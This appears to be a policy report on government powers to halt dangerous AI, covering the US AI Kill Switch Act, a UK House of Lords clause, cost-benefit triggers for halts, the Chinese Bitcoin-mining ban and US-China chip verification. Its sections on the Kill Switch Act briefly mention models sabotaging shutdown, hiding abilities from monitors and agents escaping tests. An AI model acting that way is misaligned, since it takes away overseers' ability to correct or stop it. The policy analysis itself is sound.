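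Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, most clearly divides responsibility between developers and the authorities. Developers must act after a serious incident and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension.

Many of the other laws let the regulated company judge whether the trigger has been met. European operators, for instance, must follow the system developer's instructions when watching for danger. California and New York define reportable incidents fairly precisely, but neither law specifies what the office receiving a report must do with it.

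The survey understates what governments can do, because Perez left out laws that were not written mainly for AI. Export controls stopped Anthropic's models in June, and data protection law stopped ChatGPT in Italy. The count is better evidence of how little legislators have planned for this problem.

### Perez's proposed reforms

An AI agent depends on a model, connections to outside tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips inside them and a power supply. Different companies often control these, and no law in the survey covers the servers, the chips or the power. Perez would require each of these companies to be able to stop its part, and would authorize the agency overseeing the system to order cloud companies and other infrastructure providers to interrupt an agent when serious harm is imminent.

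Each order would name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, state the conditions for restarting, and expire after a short period unless officials showed that the order was still needed. The companies would agree on a shutdown plan before launching a system. Voluntary cooperation can work but is fragile. When security companies and internet registries worked together against the Conficker computer worm in 2008, one participant recalled that the group could not force anyone to do anything, "because they'd quit".

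Attackers would also have reason to forge a stop command. If a data centre shut down whenever it received an official-looking message, a hostile state could switch off a rival's AI by sending one. Perez therefore wants operators to verify both the sender and the sender's authority, using equipment that the AI agent cannot control.

Some researchers propose building chips that stop working unless someone regularly renews their permission to run. Officials could then halt a developer by not renewing that permission. But such chips are not ready, and a government that forgot to renew permission could shut down a hospital's computers.

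Other proposals assume that some attempts to halt AI will fail. Banks could briefly hold large transfers made by AI agents so that someone could cancel them. Hospitals and utilities could keep records where no agent can alter them. These measures would limit the damage done before a halt, but they would not make the halt faster.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to stop a model from producing output, cut off users or shut the system down. The Secretary would act through the government's cybersecurity agency and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

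The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at current cloud prices. At $2 per chip per hour, that is 100,000 chips running for about three weeks. It applies only if the company also offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The department would update these definitions annually, which matters because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to build a dangerous model.

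Before issuing an order, the Secretary must find that a "covered incident" has already occurred. The term covers unintended behaviour by a model that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. It also covers a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities from a monitoring system or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. A model that disabled its monitoring could therefore qualify before it hurt anyone. Events during "structured testing" do not count.

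A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practical, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would verify compliance through inspections or other checks. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

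The department could fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it would have to obey. One with annual revenue of $30 billion takes in about $82 million a day and could pay the fine with about a quarter of that. The department could impose the fine only after a hearing, though the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order sooner.

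The emergency power would take effect as soon as the bill became law. The duty to maintain an off-switch would come later, because the department would have 90 days to write the rule. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting, and it does not mention compensation.

In early October the bill was with a House subcommittee and had only its two original sponsors, according to Perez. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

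### Would the bill reach internal models, training or the July attack?

The bill might cover a model used only inside a company. It applies only to companies that sell "such technology", and a company's lawyers could argue that this means the particular model. The government could answer that a developer that sells any large model is covered, and that the power then extends to its other large models. A laboratory with no products would not be covered, however dangerous its work.

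The bill does not list training among the things the Secretary can stop. An order to stop a model's output would halt reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's Control Room does, but probably not pre-training. The list is not exhaustive, so the Secretary could still try to order a full training halt, but a judge might doubt that Congress had granted such a large power without mentioning it. A new run might also fall below the $100 million threshold for its first few weeks.

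The bill's wording fits neither the July attack nor the June export order well, though *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents it as an answer to both. The July attack started in a test, so OpenAI could claim the bill's exclusion for structured testing. The government could reply that the test ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines one kind of testing, red-teaming, as taking place "in a controlled environment". But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. In the June case, Amazon's researchers found the flaw in Fable while testing it, and no one had reported any harm.

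The bill's published text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI confirmed its role in the attack, which may explain why the bill fits the attack poorly. It would apply more clearly to the escape of 20 September, because the model was being trained, not tested.

Congress could fix most of this by letting the Secretary act when an incident is imminent, adding training to the list, and limiting the exclusion to tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

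### Britain's proposed "last-resort" powers

British MPs had a similar proposal before them several weeks earlier. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) sets out an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, known as new clause 12 or NC12. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted it, and eleven other MPs from several parties sponsored it. The campaign group ControlAI says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked on the amendment with Sobel.

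The clause would have allowed regulations giving a minister the power to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped compromise an important computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk, but could have acted before a catastrophe happened. The AI system would have had to be available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so a model used only by its developer would not have been covered.

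The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June but did not add it to the bill. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, then proposed a revised version in the House of Lords, which appears in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). The revised version would cover any AI system, including an internal one, that operated from a data centre and had caused the compromise. It would put duties on AI companies as well as data centre operators, and those who failed to meet them could face up to two years in prison.

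| Precondition | AI Kill Switch Act | House of Lords clause |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of State |
| Trigger | An incident has occurred | A network is compromised and catastrophe is reasonably likely |
| Training and internal use | Unclear | Yes, by closing the data centre |
| Evidence | Subpoenas and investigations | Incident reports before a restart |
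| Means of stopping | Required | Required, with regular exercises |
| Review | Secretary within 5 days, then a court | High Court, with no deadline |
| Restart condition | None | Report the incident and prevent a repeat |
| Compensation | None | High Court can order it |
| Expiry of the order | None | None, but a report to Parliament within 7 days |

As worded, the clause would let a minister act only after an important network had been compromised. A laboratory's warning that its unfinished model might soon attack a power station would not be enough. Clement-Jones described the power more broadly, saying it could halt a runaway system "before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Ministers would also have to make detailed regulations before they could use the power, so passing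 the clause during a crisis would not help much.

The British government rejected the idea of an AI kill switch on 11 September. Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government reasoned that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere. That is true of misuse by foreign hackers, but a domestic block would help if a model were malfunctioning inside British hospitals.

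Ministers chose instead to improve their ability to investigate and respond. On 12 October the AI minister, Narayan, announced a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). A week later the government proposed its own amendment to help officials understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

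The bill was still before Parliament in late October. If the government's amendment passes, Britain will have better access to evidence but will still rely on the Civil Contingencies Act for a shutdown.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which goes further than the Kill Switch Act by covering AI development directly. It would outlaw AI that surpasses human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

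The bill is mainly a prohibition rather than an emergency tool. Officials would not have to find that a particular model had become dangerous before acting, which could avoid months of argument. But its effect would depend on how it defines a precursor, and the magazine *Reason* argued in November that it would criminalise AI that already exists. The bill has not passed and will lapse in January along with the Kill Switch Act. Casar has said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress.

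### How much evidence should a halt require?

One way to set the trigger for a halt is to compare the expected cost of a disaster with the cost of the halt. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster if nobody acts, *C* its cost and *S* the cost of the halt. If the halt would remove the whole risk, it is worthwhile when *p* × *C* is greater than *S*, so the trigger would be a probability of *S* ÷ *C*.

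Suppose officials fear that a model will disable a national power grid, which would cost $500 billion. That figure and the costs of the three halts below are invented for illustration.

| Halt | Cost of stopping | Threshold if it removes all the risk | Threshold if it removes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer's training, two weeks | $500 million | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Public access to one model, two weeks | $2 billion | 0.4% | 0.8% |
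| Whole sector, three months | $50 billion | 10% | 20% |

If the probability were 1 per cent, the expected cost of doing nothing would be $5 billion. That would justify stopping one developer's training or withdrawing one model, but not halting the whole sector for three months.

New evidence can quickly change whether officials should stop a training run. Suppose they start with a 1 in 10,000 probability that the model is dangerous, and it then fails a test that dangerous models fail 50 times as often as safe ones. The probability rises to about 1 in 200. Officials should now stop the run, even if doing so would remove only half the risk.

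Suppose halting a training run costs $500 million, and each run has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. Halting 200 such runs would cost $100 billion and prevent one disaster on average, so the policy would be sensible even though nearly every halt would look like a mistake afterwards. If the law required officials to show that disaster was more likely than not, as courts do in most civil cases, they would have to wait until the expected loss from a run exceeded $250 billion, 500 times the cost of halting it.

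Estimating *p* is the hard part because experts looking at the same test results could differ by a factor of a hundred. Anyone who believes that AI could kill everyone can also set *C* so high that a tiny probability justifies almost any halt. A halt can itself create dangers, for example by taking security tools away from defenders, and officials would have to add those dangers to *S*.

Legislators therefore shouldn't leave this calculation to a minister during an emergency. They could use it beforehand to choose concrete triggers for a halt. A failed test or a model's escape from a secure environment might justify a short halt at one company, while halting the whole sector would require evidence that several developers' models shared the problem.

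### The case against fast powers

The most immediate danger is that officials would use emergency powers over AI against companies they dislike. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this easy to imagine. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

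One court found a version of the label to be retaliation, while an appeals court upheld another version. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

An official who could halt a company's training on reasonable suspicion would have far more leverage in a dispute like this. The threat alone might make a company give in, since a company negotiating a contract could not be sure that a judge would help it in time. A kill-switch law would also require companies to keep the kind of control over their models that the appeals court accepted as a security risk, so officials could punish a developer under one law for obeying another.

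Foreign customers also worry about relying on American technology. In the Commons debate on 16 June, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, cited the American order against Fable as a reason not to dismiss the risk of depending on foreign technology, according to Hansard. ITPro reports that 74 per cent of respondents to a Proton survey were worried about losing access to online services. Proton sells alternatives to American services, so it benefits from that worry.

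False alarms would do harm beyond the disruption each halt causes. After several, officials might hesitate in a real emergency. Developers might also run fewer tests, or word the results more cautiously, if one bad result could shut down their most valuable project. The government could then know less about the risks it is trying to protect the public from.

Emergency measures also tend to outlast their causes. By January 2024, American presidents had declared 69 national emergencies using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and 39 were still in force, according to the Congressional Research Service. These emergencies typically last nearly a decade. President Carter declared the oldest in 1979, after Iranians took American embassy staff hostage. It was still in force more than 40 years after the hostages came home in 1981.

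Most of these emergencies support sanctions, and some continue because the underlying dispute is unresolved. But each one already expires after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents routinely do. An expiry date on an AI halt would therefore be a weak safeguard if the person who ordered the halt could extend it alone.

These objections are serious, but some apply at least as strongly to the current situation. The June order came without published reasons, a deadline or an independent test of the evidence. Anthropic objected to it but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Without a proper law, a frightened government would probably still act, using whatever powers it already had.

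### Safeguards that would not slow the first order

Most safeguards can come after the halt starts. A law could let one official stop an activity for 72 hours on reasonable grounds, then require a judge and an independent technical panel to approve a longer halt. After 30 days, the legislature would have to vote on any extension. The government would need stronger evidence at each stage, so a false alarm would usually end within days, and no president or minister could extend a halt indefinitely.

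The law could guard against retaliation by requiring the official to apply the same published test to every developer and explain why a rival with a similar model is still operating. It could also bar officials who handle a company's government contracts from taking part in the decision. The company should see the unclassified evidence immediately, and a judge with security clearance could examine the rest.

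Independent evaluators would make abuse and honest mistakes less likely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing outside experts inside frontier laboratories, with the same access as employees and the right to publish what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this, but Perez notes that they have done so only by contract. The law would therefore have to guarantee the evaluators' access for officials to rely on them. Connecticut will test a more limited version from 2027 to 2030, approving up to five organisations to check models for companies that volunteer.

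The law could also protect companies that report problems with their own models. A developer that promptly reported a failed test might get a shorter halt and immunity from fines, while one that hid the failure would face the maximum penalty.

Compensation is harder to get right. If the government had to pay for every false alarm, officials might wait too long to order a halt, and a reckless developer could profit from being stopped. If it never paid, officials would have less reason to keep a halt short. A reasonable compromise would be to pay nothing for the first few days, then cover direct costs such as idle chips if the company had cooperated and the danger turned out not to exist. In the training example, even the full $500 million would be one thousandth of the loss the government feared.

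## Would a halt in one country hold while others continued?

A government can stop AI work only where it can enforce its laws. If the United States halted frontier AI, developers in China could carry on, and some of the American work might move abroad or continue in secret. This problem matters more the longer a halt lasts. China faced it in 2021 when it banned cryptocurrency mining, probably the closest any country has come to shutting down one kind of computing nationwide.

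### What happened after China banned Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to guess a number. The winner adds the latest transactions to a shared record and earns new coins. The total number of guesses per second, called the hashrate, measures mining activity. Researchers at Cambridge University estimate each country's share from location data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their efforts.

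In June 2021 China banned mining and told banks to stop handling Bitcoin transactions, Citi Newsroom reported.

| Date | China's share of world mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | Over 75% |
| April 2021 | About 46% |
| July 2021 | Effectively zero |
| End of 2021 | 21% |
| October 2025 | 14% |

*New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) shows that China's share of bitcoin mining was already dropping sharply before the crackdown, so the ban didn't cause the whole decline.

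Worldwide, mining fell by 38 per cent at first, then grew by 20 per cent over July and August, apparently because some owners had moved their machines abroad. That would have left it about a quarter below its old level. By April 2022 mining had reached a new record, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining new data reveal a surprising resurgence*. The ban held world mining below its previous peak for ten months at most. By then the United States had 38 per cent of the total and Kazakhstan 13 per cent.

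China's share of bitcoin mining probably never fell to zero. According to the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*, many miners seem to have used foreign proxies to make their machines appear to be abroad until they thought it was safe to stop hiding. An official relying on the July figures would have concluded that the ban had worked completely.

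The ban was still in force in late 2025, when China had the third-largest share of Bitcoin mining in the world. Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban* attributes the recovery to cheap electricity and a boom in data centre construction. The 14% estimate comes from a different tracker, Hashrate Index, so it may not be strictly comparable with Cambridge's. Still, a government with unusually strong control over its companies could not keep this kind of computing stopped.

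### Would AI chips be as hard to stop as mining machines?

A cryptocurrency mining machine is portable and works alone, needing only electricity and an ordinary internet connection, and its owner can stay anonymous. Frontier training needs powerful cooling and very fast connections between thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. An H100-type chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so a cluster of 100,000 would draw about 140 megawatts, which a proxy could not hide.

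Smaller AI jobs are more like mining because they are easier to hide. A thousand chips would draw about 1.4 megawatts, which a factory or office complex might use without attracting attention. A government could probably stop the largest training runs more completely than China stopped mining, but it might do no better against small experiments.

Bitcoin also rewards miners who continue when others stop. The system issues new coins at a roughly steady rate, so when Chinese miners shut down, the remaining miners earned more. AI companies have a weaker version of this incentive. If an access halt cut customers off from an American model, many would pay a rival instead, and the rival could spend the money on training.

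### How AI work could continue elsewhere

Rival developers abroad would undermine a halt in one country fastest, because they would never have stopped. An American developer could also rent chips in another country and continue there, unless the order covered its work worldwide.

People can also keep using and training open-weight models. *America First*, an essay about open models, says the foreign teams that build them are only months behind the frontier. If a danger came from an ability found only in the newest American models, open-weight models might not have it yet, which would give officials a little time.

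Moving chips takes longer. Bitcoin miners needed about two months to get some of their machines running abroad, but moving an AI cluster would probably take many months because it needs a suitable building, a large power supply and skilled engineers. Chips not yet installed would be easier to divert. An owner could also report working chips as broken and run them somewhere else.

Researchers can leave within weeks, taking their knowledge of methods with them. A sector halt would give them the strongest reason to go because it would stop their research as well as training. Inspectors can't track the ideas researchers share with new employers the way they can count chips.

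Better training methods weaken a halt even if everyone obeys it. By estimates Barnett cites, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today might take between about 1,700 and 33,000 in a year, few enough to escape a limit that covers only the biggest clusters.

In a two-week pause, only foreign rivals and open-weight models would matter much, because the other channels would have little time to develop. All the channels would matter in a year-long pause.

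A halt in the United States would also slow some progress abroad, because foreign developers learn from American models. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. But existing American models would still be worth stealing during a halt, because a thief with the weights could continue training the model while its developer waited for permission to resume.

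### How long would the American lead last?

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the US leads China in AI research by a few months, meaning that the best Chinese models are about as capable as the best American models were that long ago. The estimate is imprecise because models have different strengths and some of the best American models are unreleased.

If the United States leads China by *L* months and then stops all progress, China would catch up after *L* ÷ *r* months, where *r* is China's pace during the halt divided by the pace at which American developers built up their lead.

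The first column of results below assumes that China moves as fast as the Americans did, so *r* is 1. The second assumes that the Americans had been 1.9 times as fast, which is about the ratio Parrack suggests for a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, if their models were equally capable.

| American lead at the start | Time to lose it, equal pace | Time to lose it, slower Chinese pace |
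|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 5.7 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 11.4 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 17.1 months |

A two-week pause would use up about 8 per cent of a six-month American lead if China advanced at the American pace, and 4 per cent if it advanced at the slower pace. The Americans could also restore their lead after a pause if they kept their advantage in speed. During a three-month pause, China would make three months of progress at its own pace. If the Americans then resumed at 1.9 times that pace, they would gain 0.9 months of Chinese progress every month and restore the old gap in about 3.3 months.

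China could also speed up. It could pool its compute in one national project while American companies stayed separate, or get more chips if US export controls failed, both of which Parrack considers. If China went twice as fast as the Americans had, a six-month lead would last three months. Catching up can also be easier than moving ahead, because a follower knows that a result is possible and may know roughly how to get it.

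The table assumes a complete sector halt. A narrower halt would give up less of the lead but would also gain less time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that delaying a pre-training run by six weeks, with other research continuing, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks the model behind this figure somewhat underestimates the delay.

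Restricting what companies do with a finished model would do more. Some researchers propose a waiting period during which a developer could not use a new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that imposing a 60- to 90-day wait on every new model from January 2027 would delay AI able to take over AI research by about two months. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a government wanting more time should restrict internal use as well as large training runs.

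### Does a one-sided pause hand over the lead?

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, argues that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. Amodei partly agrees. According to Berkowitz, he wrote in September that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies lead their authoritarian rivals, and that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead if democracies slowed further. Amodei still wants a slower pace, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

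Anthropic, Amodei's company, would lose money from a one-sided halt, which is a reason to treat this judgement with caution but doesn't make it wrong. The company has separately argued that democracies must stay ahead in AI, and that they already have a substantial lead in compute and should not waste it.

Parrack uses the same lead to defend slowing down. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If China had one unit of compute and used half of it for research, the United States could use the same amount for research and have 8.5 units left for everything else, 17 times as much as China's remaining half. It could keep pace with Chinese research and still run far more AI in its economy and armed forces.

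This argument is stronger for limiting research than for stopping it. Parrack defines pacing as running research below its maximum speed while companies keep deploying AI. After a complete halt, spare chips would not produce new methods by themselves. The nine-to-one advantage would mainly help the United States recover afterwards.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules most advocates want would reduce a tenfold American compute advantage by only 1 or 2 per cent. That estimate does not cover a pause, and the essay notes that most people who want a complete pause want both countries to stop.

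Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have American developers resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead is far too short for that, so he thinks an agreement with China will probably be necessary.

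Supporters and opponents of a pause both accept that a long one-sided pause could lose the lead. They disagree more about how dangerous it is to continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer to stop together. Governments are in that position only if the race is worth winning. If two governments both believed that an unrestrained race would probably end in disaster, each would prefer to stop as long as it trusted the other to do the same. They would then mainly need proof that the other was complying.

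The fear of losing the lead is therefore a good argument against a one-sided halt of a year, but a weak one against an emergency pause of two weeks. It is much less certain that a short pause would persuade China to negotiate. Chinese leaders might see it as evidence that the danger was real, or as a chance to catch up. In September, Berkowitz saw no similar change of mind in China's AI industry. The United States would also have to restart on time if the talks failed, which would be politically difficult if the original danger remained.

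### What the 2026 proposals would bind anyone to do

In a 4 June blog post about AI that can build its own successor, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development (Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Anthropic did not promise to stop on its own, and warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead (TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026)).

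In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that American antitrust law might prevent even willing companies from coordinating a pause. The government could perhaps solve this with a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, but officials would need to prepare it before an emergency.

Employees of frontier developers published a statement on 28 July asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The statement did not commit signatories to stop their own work. It had 1,134 signatures when SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported it, and soon had more than 1,200. Signatories included Amodei, several other Anthropic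 founders and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) proposed three steps. Companies would first admit outside evaluators, then developers in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The essay states that pacing does not mean halting training.

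Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who lead or help lead three rival developers, endorsed the essay within nine hours. None of their public messages included a date or a limit. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, especially when the company proposing the slowdown is ahead.

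On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing that frontier developers should have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it created no legal duties. Its controls might help a company notice a reason to stop, but they don't commit the company to stopping.

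Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines possible American legislation, including power for the government to block dangerous releases and internal training, and an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. Anthropic said it would voluntarily try a 14-day waiting period. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if developers kept to it throughout the coming acceleration, would delay AI able to take over AI research by about two weeks.

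The same day, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement to keep AI under human control. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 is a suitable place to negotiate because it includes both China and the United States. But no country has yet accepted any obligation under the compact, and the areas it would cover do not include an emergency halt.

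| Proposal | Who is committed | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June post | Nobody | Nothing |
| Employees' July statement | Nobody | Nothing |
| Amodei's September essay | Anthropic | Admit outside evaluators |
| White House accord | Six companies, without legal force | Set up controls and audits |
| Amodei's November essay | Anthropic, as an experiment | Wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones |
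| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Nothing yet |

None of the six would require any developer to stop during an emergency, or require China and the United States to stop together. The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could speed up detection if one country's model attacked systems in the other, but officials on both sides would still have to decide what to do.

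### How two countries could check each other's chips

An agreement to halt would need verification, since governments would suspect each other of continuing in secret. Chips are the most practical thing to check because developers need many of them and only a few companies make the most advanced ones.

Each country would first declare how many AI chips it had and where they were. Inspectors would compare the declarations with production and sales records, then count the chips at each site. The countries could then switch the chips off, or allow approved work to continue once reliable monitoring software existed.

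The count would have to be very accurate. If the United States has nine times as much compute as China, China could have had at most a tenth of Epoch AI's world total for March 2026, or the equivalent of about 2 million H100 chips. A 1 per cent error in China's declaration would leave 20,000 unaccounted for, too few for a training run needing 100,000 chips but enough for two needing 10,000. Inspectors could therefore be fairly confident of finding the largest hidden runs well before they could rule out smaller ones.

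Electricity records might also reveal a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, which would draw about 14 megawatts, although many factories use as much. Satellites may be able to detect whether a very large site is still giving off heat. Internet addresses are less reliable evidence, because miners under the Bitcoin ban could disguise them far more easily than a building's power supply.

Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests a simpler agreement, in which the United States and China would limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each could build. Both could check most large construction sites by satellite without entering any laboratory. But the limit would leave existing chips running, so it would not work as an emergency stop. It would slow growth in the number of chips that a later halt would have to cover.

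If two governments began negotiating inspections after an alarm, they would probably spend much of a short pause arguing about access. American developers would worry that Chinese inspectors might steal their methods, and China would have the same worry about American inspectors. The countries could reduce that risk by agreeing beforehand on which sites to open, what equipment inspectors could bring and how close they could get to the machines. They could test the arrangement by shutting down one cluster in each country for a day and letting the other side check that it was off.
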